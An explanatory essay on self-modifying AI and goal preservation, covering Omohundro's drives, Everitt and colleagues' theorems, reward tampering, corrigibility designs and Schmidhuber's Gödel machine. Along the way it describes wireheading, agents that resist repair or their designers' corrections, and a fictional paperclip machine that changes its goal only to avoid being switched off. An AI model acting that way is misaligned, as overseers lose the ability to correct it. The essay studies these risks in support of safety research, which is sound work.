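# Can a self-improving AI rewrite away its original goal, and can a Gödel machine prevent it?

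## How a self-modifying machine could lose its original goal

A self-modifying machine is a computer system that can change its own program. Programmers usually write, test and install each new version of a program, but a machine that rewrites itself could keep improving without them. Its program also contains its goal and the code that makes it act on that goal, so a rewrite can change what the machine pursues as well as how well it pursues it.

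In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro asked whether such systems will still behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement. Four years earlier, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself, including its goal, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current goal. A much simpler machine helps show what such a proof would have to protect.

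### Utility functions, policies and rewrites

The designers of a home heating controller want warm rooms in the morning and a low gas bill, but these aims conflict. They settle the conflict with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for better ones. For example, starting the boiler early might score 8 after a frosty night but only 6 after a mild one, because some of the gas is wasted. Starting it late might score 9 after a mild night but only 2 after a frosty one, because everyone gets up in the cold.

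The controller has to choose before it knows the weather, so it compares the expected utility of each choice. To calculate this, it multiplies the utility u of each possible outcome by its probability p and adds the results: U = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ (Wahde, 2007, *Utility and Rational Decision-Making*). If the chance of frost is 30%, an early start has an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6 and a late start has 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9, so the controller starts late. If the chance of frost is 50%, the early start has the higher expected utility, 7 compared with 5.5.

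The controller's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from everything that has happened so far. Self-modification is any act by which a system changes its own program, including its policy or its utility function. Ordinary learning need not count as self-modification. If the controller learns that the house cools faster in a strong wind and starts the boiler earlier on windy nights, it may be applying the same rule as before to a longer history. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) make the same distinction in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, where they explain that standard learning algorithms follow a single policy throughout, even though their responses to a given situation change as they learn.

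The original goal is the objective that the designers gave the system, in the form of its first utility function. A machine can lose it in two ways. It may replace the function with another one, so that a heating controller, for example, now scores only the gas bill. Or the function may stay in memory unaltered while the policy stops acting on it, which someone who inspected only the stored goal would miss. Everitt and colleagues therefore judge a self-modifying system by its expected utility under the first utility function, given what its later versions will do. By that standard, a single cold morning doesn't show that the controller has lost its goal, since a controller with its goal intact can still be unlucky with the weather.

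### Three routes to the loss

The most discussed way a machine could lose its original goal is by deliberately replacing it. The system evaluates a new utility function, finds some advantage in it, and installs it. In a crude example, a boiler controller could give itself the function "score 10 whatever happens" and would then have no reason to light the boiler.

A machine can also lose its goal by accident. Suppose the controller rewrites its planning code to run faster, and the new code reads the thermometers in Fahrenheit while the target stays at 20, which was meant as Celsius. A bedroom at 10 °C now reads 50, above the target, so the boiler stays off. The utility function still ranks warm bedrooms above cold ones, but that ranking no longer affects what the machine does. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro singles out the danger that a system will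 make an otherwise attractive change that "subtly changes its goals", because the damage would affect everything the system did afterwards.

The remaining way a machine could lose its goal is by optimizing a proxy score, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The controller cannot test every candidate rewrite for a whole winter, so it tests each one for an hour and checks the thermometer in the hall. One rewrite closes the bedroom valves slightly, which brings the hall closer to 20 degrees. The next closes them further. Each rewrite raises the score and passes the test while the bedrooms get colder. A better test might catch accidental damage, but here the test itself causes the machine to move away from its goal.

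The same confusion can be in the goal from the beginning. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to maximize that number, the robot can increase the number without playing chess. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that such a machine has not changed its goal, which was always to increase the number, and that its designers were mistaken about what they had built. That seems right, so even a safeguard that perfectly preserves a machine's original utility function may not make the machine do what its designers wanted.

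### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

There is a well-known argument that a machine will rarely replace its goal deliberately, because a successor with a different goal would serve the present one badly. Omohundro (2008) made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* as part of a wider claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defines as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Goal preservation is one of these drives.

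The argument starts from a system that has a goal, can predict the effects of its actions to some extent, and chooses the actions most likely to achieve the goal. One action available to it is changing its own software. Omohundro points out that this action is unusually important because it affects all later ones. The benefits of a faster algorithm and the harm from a corrupted goal both last as long as the system runs. The system therefore has reason to study its own workings before changing them.

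A self-modifying machine also has reason to state its goal explicitly. Its designers may have left the goal implicit in a complicated program, and later versions of the machine will make further changes. If those changes are to serve the present goal, it should be stated clearly enough for later versions to find.

Omohundro uses a theorem from economics to argue that the clear statement should take the form of a utility function. According to the theorem, any agent that does not behave as if it were maximizing some expected utility can be made to give up resources for nothing, by its own standards. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who can keep circling between them, paying for every trip. A self-improving system would have an incentive to remove such weaknesses, including those that no competitor has yet discovered.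 This is the weakest step in the argument, because a system that never meets anyone able to exploit its circular preferences may lose very little by keeping them, and removing them also takes effort. Omohundro allows for this by adding the condition that the repair must not use too many resources.

A system with an explicit utility function can judge a proposed replacement only by the function it already has. Miller and colleagues give the example of a machine that aims to produce paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It would have to judge which goal will lead to more paperclips, and that will usually be the old one.

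The same is true of the heating controller. Suppose it compares two successors, one that keeps the present utility function and one that counts only the gas saved. On a night with a 50% chance of frost, the first successor starts the boiler early and the second waits. By the present function, these choices are worth 7 and 5.5. On a night with a 30% chance, both successors wait, so they score the same. The gas-saving successor can never score higher than the first, because the first already picks whatever the present function ranks highest. The gas-saving successor would score very well by its own function, but the controller doesn't use that function to choose between them.

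The comparison assumes that the two successors are equally capable, that the controller predicts them correctly, and that it judges them by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues later turned the argument into a theorem and found that it needs both the foresight and the use of the present function, and a machine can be built without either. Having a reason to be careful also does not make the controller able to be careful. It could still make the Fahrenheit mistake, even though the result would be a disaster by its own standard. If the machine approves its rewrites by a proxy score, such as the hall thermometer's reading, it is not judging them by its utility function, so the argument does not apply.

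### The exceptions

Omohundro described three situations in which a system would have reason to change its utility function after all. He attributes all three to the fact that a utility function is physically stored in the machine. The comparison between the two successors assumed that a stored function matters only through the actions it leads to, so the result can change when the storage itself matters.

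A machine could lose its original goal if that goal refers to its own definition. Omohundro imagines a system whose utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero. The only way for it to score well is to overwrite the function with a constant zero. The system then values every outcome equally, so it has no reason to do anything further or to reverse the change. He thinks nobody is likely to want such a machine.

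If the utility function takes up a large share of the system's memory, the system may also benefit from deleting the parts it will probably never need. Miller and colleagues mention a harmless version, in which a machine is to pursue one aim if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the machine has settled the conjecture, it no longer needs one of the two aims. Deleting a part that is merely unlikely to matter is riskier. A heating controller in a dry town might delete its provisions for flooding and then face a flood. Omohundro considers this exception improbable as well.

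Omohundro takes the remaining case more seriously. It concerns threats, and he credits it to Carl Shulman. Suppose a rival is certain to attack a system. The system would lose 10 units in the attack and another 3 if it retaliated, and retaliating would recover nothing. A threat to retaliate is then empty, because the system does better not to retaliate once it has been attacked, and the rival can work this out. Now suppose the system adds a term to its utility function that values revenge, and lets the rival see it. If the chance of an attack falls to 10%, the expected loss falls from 10 units to 0.1 × 13 = 1.3. The system should make the change, judging by its *old* utility function. This works only if the rival believes what it sees, a difficulty that Omohundro acknowledges.

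Philosophers had studied this problem before it came up for machines. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses situations in which an agent's preferences affect how other agents choose. Miller and colleagues extend Omohundro's case from threats to promises and bargaining, and they argue that a rational system should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to better satisfy its current one. For a system to have such a reason to change, they add, it must ordinarily care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. A machine far more powerful than everything around it would have no such reason. They suggest that a machine among many equal rivals might give up almost all of its original goal to survive.

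They offer that last outcome as a possibility and illustrate it with a piece of fiction, with no experiment behind it. In the story, a paperclip machine changes its goal to give equal weight to its programmers' wishes, because otherwise they would switch it off and there would be fewer paperclips. Later it becomes powerful enough to ignore them, but by then it no longer has the goal that would make ignoring them worthwhile. Each change was correct by the utility function in force when the machine made it, yet the original goal is gone. Requiring each change to be correct by the current utility function therefore doesn't guarantee that the machine keeps its original goal.

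### Why a proof looks like a remedy

Omohundro considers it hopeless to forbid a highly capable system from modifying itself, because the system would treat a lock on its own code as an obstacle to its goal. Even a machine with a built-in aversion to changing its code could build a second machine to do the forbidden computations. This reasoning applies only to systems clever enough to find such workarounds, but those are the ones people worry about. The alternative is to allow rewriting but add a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite.

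The strictest gate would require a proof. An axiom is a statement that a reasoner accepts without proof, as a starting point. A proof is a finite series of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it line by line. A set of axioms is consistent if no contradiction can be proved from it. In standard logic, anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a gate with inconsistent axioms could accept a proof that a ruinous rewrite is an improvement. Axioms are sound if only true statements can be proved from them, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. For example, if a controller took the false statement "The boiler burns no gas at night" as an axiom, its axioms could still be consistent, but they would not be sound.

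Requiring proof is an attractive defence against all three routes. The machine could adopt a new goal only if it first proved that doing so would raise expected utility by its present utility function. The Fahrenheit rewrite would fail because it does not raise expected utility, so sound axioms cannot prove that it does. A good reading in the hall would not be enough, because the proof must concern the whole utility function, which includes the cold bedrooms. Unlike a test, which covers only the nights that someone tried, a proof covers every night that the axioms describe, provided that they describe them correctly.

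## The chess agent that can rewrite its own utility function

Whether a machine needs such a gate depends on how it would judge rewrites without one. Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument for goal preservation and found that it holds for one way of calculating expected utility and fails for two others. They think designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build an agent that uses one of the two ways for which the argument fails.

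The example agent plays chess through a text interface. It types a move, such as "Knight F3", and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent's initial utility function equals the latest reward, and the designers expect it to earn rewards by finding good moves. But a bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

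### How the model works

At each time step in the model, the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is everything it observes in response. The chess agent's percept is the board and the reward. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. The agent also has a belief, a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept after each history and action.

Everitt and colleagues add self-modification by splitting each action into two parts. The first is what the agent does in the world, such as moving a knight. The second selects the agent's utility function for the next step, and the agent can keep its current one by selecting it again. In another version of the model, the agent selects its next policy directly. That version covers the Gödel machine. It also covers a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, because the damage changes how the rover will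 act.

The agent in this model is unrealistically powerful by design. It can make any modification at any step without using any resources. If even this agent would refuse a harmful rewrite, agents with fewer options should refuse it too.

The agent also needs a way to add up scores that continue forever. It multiplies each score by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after. A score of s at every step adds up to s/(1 − γ), which is 10s for this γ. Since no step can score more than 1, the most the agent can expect is 10.

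### Whose utility function and whose policy

A rewrite leaves the agent with an old utility function and a new one, and either could score the steps that follow. It also leaves an old policy and a new one, and the agent could predict its future moves from either. The designers settle both points, perhaps without noticing, when they write the formula for the value of an action:

Q = E[u + γV]

Here Q is the value of the action, E is the expected value over the possible percepts, u is the score at this step, and V is the value of continuing from there.

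A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its moves as if its present policy would keep choosing them. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the policy it has just selected will choose its moves.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and good chess earns an average of 0.5 a step. After the rewrite, every move scores 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer good moves, and its careless play earns only 0.1 a step in chess rewards. The agent can either play well and never rewrite, or make one more good move and install the new function in the same step. All three agents value the first plan at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

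The hedonistic agent scores every step of the other plan by the constant function, so the plan's total value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent counts chess rewards and expects to keep playing well, so it values the plan at 5. The realistic agent also counts chess rewards but foresees the careless play. It counts 0.5 for the good move and 0.1 for each later step, for a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.4.

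| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that it expects to act | Value of rewriting | Value of never rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 1.4 | 5 |

Better foresight would not help the hedonistic agent. Even if it correctly predicted its own careless play, it would still value the rewrite at 10, because the new function also gives careless play a score of 1.

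### The three theorems

According to Theorem 14 in the paper, a policy that installs the constant function at every step is optimal for hedonistic agents, whatever moves it makes in the world. This is because no policy can score more than 1 at any step, and this one always scores 1.

The agent might then resist anyone who tried to repair it. It scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so restoring its chess function would lower its expected total utility. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might care only about surviving in its altered state and could be hard to stop. They also describe a milder outcome in which the agent is indifferent to being shut down, but they don't settle which conditions lead to each outcome.

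According to Theorem 15, two policies have the same value for an ignorant agent if they make the same moves in the world and differ only in a rewrite. The agent therefore has no reason either to rewrite itself or to avoid doing so. Whether it types the command may depend on how its program breaks ties.

Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal under its initial utility function. After any series of percepts, the agent's current policy picks an action with the same value, under the initial utility function, as the action the initial policy would have picked. In symbols, Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)), where h is the history, π₁ is the initial policy and πₜ is the policy at step t.

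The proof shows that an optimal policy always selects another optimal policy as its successor. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose that at some later step the current policy chooses optimally but selects a successor that would choose badly after some percept. It could have made the same chess move and selected the first policy instead, which would have done at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. The agent's belief gives every percept some chance of occurring, so this alternative has higher expected utility. This contradicts the assumption that the current policy chose optimally.

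The theorem's guarantee covers only the agent's behaviour, so the agent can still change its stored utility function and code. The chess agent could install "half the latest reward" as its utility function, since that ranks all its options as before. It could also install faster code that makes equally good moves. Designers could try to block harmful rewrites by penalising every self-modification in the utility function, but that would also block faster code, and the theorem shows that a realistic agent does not need the penalty.

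The guarantee only covers situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy may contain absurd instructions for positions that never come up. The agent may also tamper with the program that reports its rewards, which is a different problem from changing the utility function.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes the result by calling self-modification harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. This rule is incomplete, because the ignorant agent satisfies it and is still at risk. The paper later mentions that risk, but the rule itself should include the condition on prediction.

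### Hibbard's earlier result

Omohundro's argument already had one mathematical version. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) described an agent whose policy returns both an action and the policy for the next step. In Proposition 4, he states that the optimal policy, π*, always selects itself.

Hibbard proved this by contradiction. Suppose switching to some other policy were strictly better than keeping π*. That policy would then have to do strictly better after at least one possible next observation. At that point, its choice of action and successor would have to beat the one π* makes. But π* by definition makes the best available choice, so no such policy exists.

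The result depends on how the agent breaks ties. When keeping its present policy is as good as any alternative, the agent keeps it. Hibbard asked "why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?" and pointed out that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also switches only for a strict gain. The proposition therefore shows only that one optimal policy never modifies itself. Others could be equally good by the agent's calculation and still modify themselves.

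Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. In the chess example, an ignorant agent that switches only for a strict gain would keep its utility function, because it values switching and not switching equally, at 5. This protection is fragile. If typing the command also raised the reward at that step from 0.5 to 0.6, the ignorant agent would value typing it at 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1 and do so. The realistic agent would value it at 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 and refuse. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, so it holds however the agent breaks ties.

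### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 16 assumes that the first policy is optimal, that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and that its beliefs and utility do not depend on those modifications. Each of these assumptions could fail in a real machine.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do. The chess agent knows that the command is a rewrite and how it would play afterwards. The heating controller that confused Fahrenheit with Celsius did not know what its new code would do, so the theorem does not protect it. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to replace this assumption with an ability to learn what self-modifications do.

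Some common learning algorithms fail even in very simple cases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains a test in which an agent has to reach a piece of gold. If it drinks some whisky on the way, its exploration rate rises to 0.9, so it moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to arrive. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, makes the ignorant agent's mistake here. It values each action as if the best possible actions will follow, so it values drinking the whisky as if the agent will still walk straight to the gold afterwards.

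Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved a more general version. They studied environments where the action taken can differ from the one the policy selected, for example because of damage or a supervisor's intervention. Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nothing interfered, so it does not learn to avoid damaging itself. Evolution strategies take the interference into account because they compare whole policies by the total reward they earn.

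Whether Sarsa, another standard algorithm, accounts for interference depends on which next action it uses to update its estimates. It ignores interference, as Q-learning does, if it uses the action its policy would select, but accounts for it if it uses the action that actually took place. A designer could therefore make an agent ignore interference by changing one line of code.

The assumption about beliefs and utility is also stronger than it looks. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides it into three conditions, which help explain Omohundro's exceptions. One is that the stored function must be private, so that it affects the world only through what the agent does. A system that displays a taste for revenge to deter a rival breaks this condition. Another is that scores must depend on the state of the world, not on the stored function itself. This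 rules out a machine whose goal is for its own utility function to equal zero.

The remaining condition is that the stored function must give the agent no information about how the world will behave. If people reacted to a changed function in a way that revealed something useful, the agent would have a reason to change the function just to see their reaction.

The assumption of an optimal first policy is probably the least realistic. Models like these are what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls dualistic, meaning the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it through fixed channels. Such an agent has to be larger than its environment. A real machine is a small part of the world, so it cannot work out all the world's possible futures before it acts.

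### Correction by the designers

Everitt and colleagues name three drawbacks that goal preservation has even when every assumption holds. The most serious is that a realistic agent resists correction. Suppose the designers decide that the chess agent should sometimes let beginners win, which would reduce its chess rewards to 0.3 a step. Under its current utility function, the agent values accepting the new goal at 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.2 and keeping the old one at 5. It rejects the correction, as it rejects the bug, because both lead to less utility under that function.

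A similar problem affects value learning, in which an agent starts with a provisional utility function and revises it as it learns what people want. If the agent judges the future by the provisional function, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never revises that function. A realistic agent may also remove the part of its program that explores. To discover whether its beliefs are wrong, an agent sometimes has to try actions that look worse, but these actions usually lower expected utility according to its current beliefs.

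*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* includes a small grid world that shows the conflict over correction. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

An agent that maximizes the reward it observes sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent with realistic value functions avoids the user and the special squares and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function will control all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds, as the designers wanted.

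So the agent's ignorance has an advantage. Langlois and Everitt found that algorithms that ignore interference have no incentive to hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch. Designers have to decide whether they are more worried about accidental damage to the goal or about an agent that won't let them change it. If people wrote the first utility function by hand, they probably made mistakes, so I expect the ability to correct it to matter at least as much as protection from accidents.

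Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts such corrections, and some have tried to combine this with goal preservation. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that protects its reward function from drifting but receives a correction term if its designers switch that function to another one. The term equals the value the agent expects under its normal function minus the value it expects after the switch. If those values are 5 and 3, the agent receives 2, so it gains nothing by preventing the switch. The proof that this works requires the agent's environment to meet a condition.

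*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead starts from any goal and constructs a corrigible version of it. Each action comes in two forms, one that accepts updates to the goal and one that rejects them without penalty. The new goal scores each action by what it would be worth if the agent rejected updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. If the best chess move is worth 5 and the bonus is 0.1, the agent scores 5.1 by making the move and accepting updates. Locking the designers out gains the agent nothing, because it can already reject their updates without penalty. If the lock took 0.2 off its score, it would end up with only 4.8. Neither design helps the agent tell a good correction from a bad one, so the designers' mistakes would still take effect.

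### Agents that are only nearly optimal

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to test whether a nearly optimal agent is nearly safe, and finds that this depends on the kind of imperfection. It measures the loss at step t as the gap between what the agent could still achieve from that step on and what it will achieve, without discounting the gap back to the start.

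The dangerous imperfection is in how the agent chooses actions. Suppose its choices can fall short of the best available value by up to a small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss can reach ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the largest possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.8 at step 21 and 6.8 at step 41. From step 45 on it is 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved.

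The loss grows because of discounting. A loss of 10 that begins at step 45 counts as only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, when seen from the first step. That is within the permitted error of 0.1, so the agent may select a series of successors that leads to this loss.

Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that does almost exactly this. It has two actions, one that scores 1 and one that scores 0, and at each step it replaces its policy with the next in a long series. With the numbers above, the first policy falls short of the optimum by only 0.097, even though only the first 44 policies take the action that scores 1 and all later ones take the action that scores 0.

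The collapse alone does not show that self-modification is to blame, because designers could also write a fixed program that works well for 44 steps and then stops. But the first policy in this series would choose almost optimally in any situation, so if someone reinstalled it at step 45, it would take the good action again. A policy that chooses this well in every situation can never deteriorate if it is fixed, but if it can select its successor, it may choose a much worse one.

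If the designers care about the future as little as the discount factor implies, they have lost at most 0.1, which they should find acceptable. But designers often choose a discount factor to make planning easier and still want the machine to work years later. For those designers, the loss at step 45 is total. A higher discount factor slows the decline. With γ at 0.99 and the same error, it takes about 690 steps to reach the maximum.

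The other imperfections are in what the agent knows, and the losses they cause do not grow with time. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong information selects successors that keep its goal and use the same wrong information. In the table below, c is the correct discount factor and k is the smallest whole number for which γᵏ is at most one half.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example with γ = 0.9 | Grows with time? |
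|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | ε = 0.1: from 0.1 to 10 | Yes |
| Utility wrong by up to ε a step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 | No |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: 1.65 | No |
| Discount factor too low | (cᵏ + cᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(1 − c) − cᵏ⁻¹(γᵏ + γᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(γᵏ⁻¹(1 − γ)) | c = 0.99: 87.2 out of 100 | No |

The bound for a wrong utility function is twice the total error, because the agent may overrate a bad policy and underrate the best one by the same amount. The last row shows that a loss can be very large without growing. One plan gives seven perfect steps followed by nothing, and another gives seven empty steps followed by perfect ones forever. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values these plans at 5.2 and 4.8, so it prefers the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2.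 The agent makes this mistake whether or not it can modify itself.

When an agent has several of these imperfections, their bounds add up, so any error in choosing actions brings back the growing term. If that error is zero, the growing term disappears and Theorem 16 follows by a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues recover the theorem only "almost surely", which allows exceptions for sequences of percepts with zero probability. Both papers assume that every percept has a nonzero probability, so no finite sequence can be an exception.

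These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline this fast. They assume unlimited self-modification, no human correction, and a fixed limit on errors, whereas a real machine might make many small errors and a few large ones. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Their result still removes the assurance that Theorem 16 seemed to offer, because no real machine chooses perfectly.

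Experiments with language models show how imprecise such choices can be. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly modified themselves, and the words they used for their core values stayed stable. This is weak evidence that their goals were preserved, because a model's behaviour can change while its wording stays the same. The models also evaluated their changes poorly, adopting them after a single generated conversation and never accounting for chance variation in test results. Such a system could get steadily worse while its own tests kept showing improvement.

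*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents could edit their value statements after each round of work. In a preliminary reading, the statements became longer and more specific to the task. The starting values also made less difference to the results, with the gap between the highest and lowest average scores a third as wide as when the values were fixed. The experiment does not test Theorem 16, because these agents had no utility function by which to judge an edit, but it shows agents rewriting their stated values when nothing requires them to judge the change by the old ones.

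## Schmidhuber's Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

Unlike those coding agents, a Gödel machine has to judge an edit by its old goal, and it can make the edit only after proving that it is better. Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003; fifth version December 2006). He named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to construct mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine's axioms must similarly describe its own program, because otherwise it could not prove anything about changing that program.

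### Acting and searching side by side

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer with special software. It runs once, for T steps, and T may be unknown. Everything in its storage forms one string of zeros and ones, the state s. Parts of this string hold the number of the current step (time), the inputs from the world (x), the outputs to the world (y) and the software (p). Env is the state of the outside world.

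The software starts with two main parts. The initial problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, chooses the outputs. Schmidhuber expects it to be far from perfect. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the software that it can prove are useful. The two parts share the processor, so a heating controller of this kind would keep running the boiler while it looked for a better version of itself.

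The goal is a utility function, typically this one:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here r(τ) is the reward the machine receives at step τ, and μ is the probability distribution that governs how the world reacts. E_μ is the expected value under μ, given the present state of the machine and the world. The utility is the machine's expected total reward from now until the end of its life. The formula has no discount factor, so a reward at the last step counts as much as one now.

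The machine's lifetime can depend on its actions. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of gasoline an hour and earns reward in proportion to its lifetime. It has to find hidden fuel depots and keep away from cliffs, although neither is part of its stated goal. Designers can also choose a different utility function, such as one based on the worst case instead of the average, as long as they can state it formally.

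The machine has only one life, which is one reason it uses proofs. A policy's utility depends on everything that happens until step T, so testing a policy fully would leave no time to use the result. Schmidhuber had earlier built learners that measured their reward over time and undid any self-modification that had not been followed by faster gains. Such measurements show what has helped so far, but a proof can cover future steps.

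### Six kinds of axiom

The proofs start from axioms that the designers put into the initial software. There are six kinds.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the storage | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps |
| Reward | What inputs are worth, and what operations and outputs cost | The total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11 |
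| Environment | How the world may react to outputs | The world follows some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | The rules of probability, arithmetic and string handling | The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 |
| Initial state | The contents of the storage at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u |

The hardware and initial-state axioms let the machine work out what its own program will do, as a programmer does when tracing code by hand. The reward axioms account for computing time, so a long search for a proof lowers the machine's utility if the machine could have earned reward in that time.

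The environment axioms contain what the designers know or assume about the world. They can be very weak, such as an assumption that the inputs come from some computable distribution, or strong enough to predict every input exactly. Weak axioms are more likely to be true, but less follows from them, so the machine may be unable to prove the benefit of a good rewrite.

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine can use formal proof even in an uncertain world. It may be unable to prove that an event will happen, but it can prove statements about probabilities and expected rewards, as machine learning researchers do all the time. One of his sample theorems concerns a machine that is in a certain state and has just received a certain input. According to the theorem, there is a step within the next 15,597 at which another given input will arrive with a probability above 99.8%.

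### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms describe the machine's storage at step 1, and the axioms are themselves in that storage. This looks impossible, because no string can contain a complete copy of itself and have room for anything else. The solution is to store a shorter description together with instructions for expanding it. The following line does this in English:

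Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this line writes out the whole line, even though it contains a copy of only its first half. Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares quines to the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself. One part builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller operates both. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself. The new machine gets its blueprint from the copier, so no blueprint has to contain another one.

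A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene generalizes the idea. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves as f(e) does. If f takes any program x and produces a Gödel machine whose axioms describe x, then some program e behaves like a Gödel machine whose axioms describe e. On this point, Schmidhuber remarks only that software can include a program that prints the software.

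### The six proof instructions

The initial proof searcher runs small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, that write proofs. Listing all possible proofs in order of length would be simpler, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A short technique can produce a long proof, just as a few lines of code can print a long table.

A proof technique may read any part of the storage and calculate in a scratch area, but it can build a proof and propose a rewrite only through six instructions.

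| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | Adds the nth axiom to the proof |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | Applies inference rule k to theorems m and n and adds the result |
| delete-theorem(m) | Removes theorem m to free storage |
| set-switchprog(m, n) | Copies bits m to n of the scratch area into the slot for the proposed rewriting program, *switchprog* |
| state2theorem(m, n) | Adds a theorem that records the observed contents of bits m to n |
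| check() | Tests whether the last theorem justifies running *switchprog* |

Every line of a proof is therefore an axiom, an observation or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. If a technique tries to use a rule where it does not apply, the searcher stops the technique. A badly written or even random technique can waste time but cannot endanger the goal. An error in the axioms or in the code that carries out the six instructions could still endanger it.

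The observation instruction, state2theorem, lets the machine use facts that it could not derive from its initial state, such as the inputs it has received. But the storage may change while the instruction reads it. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9. The instruction takes 5,555 steps, so it adds the theorem that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. If reading some bits might alter them, the instruction adds no theorem.

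### How the search divides its time

The searcher can't predict which technique will succeed or how long it will take, so if it ran one technique until it finished, it might run forever. Schmidhuber adapts universal search, a method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that gives every program a share of the time and short programs the largest shares.

Each technique w has a probability P(w) = K^(−l(w)), where K is the number of instructions in the programming language and l(w) is the length of the technique. In phase i of the search, the searcher runs each technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, a limit that doubles with every phase, and then clears the scratch area.

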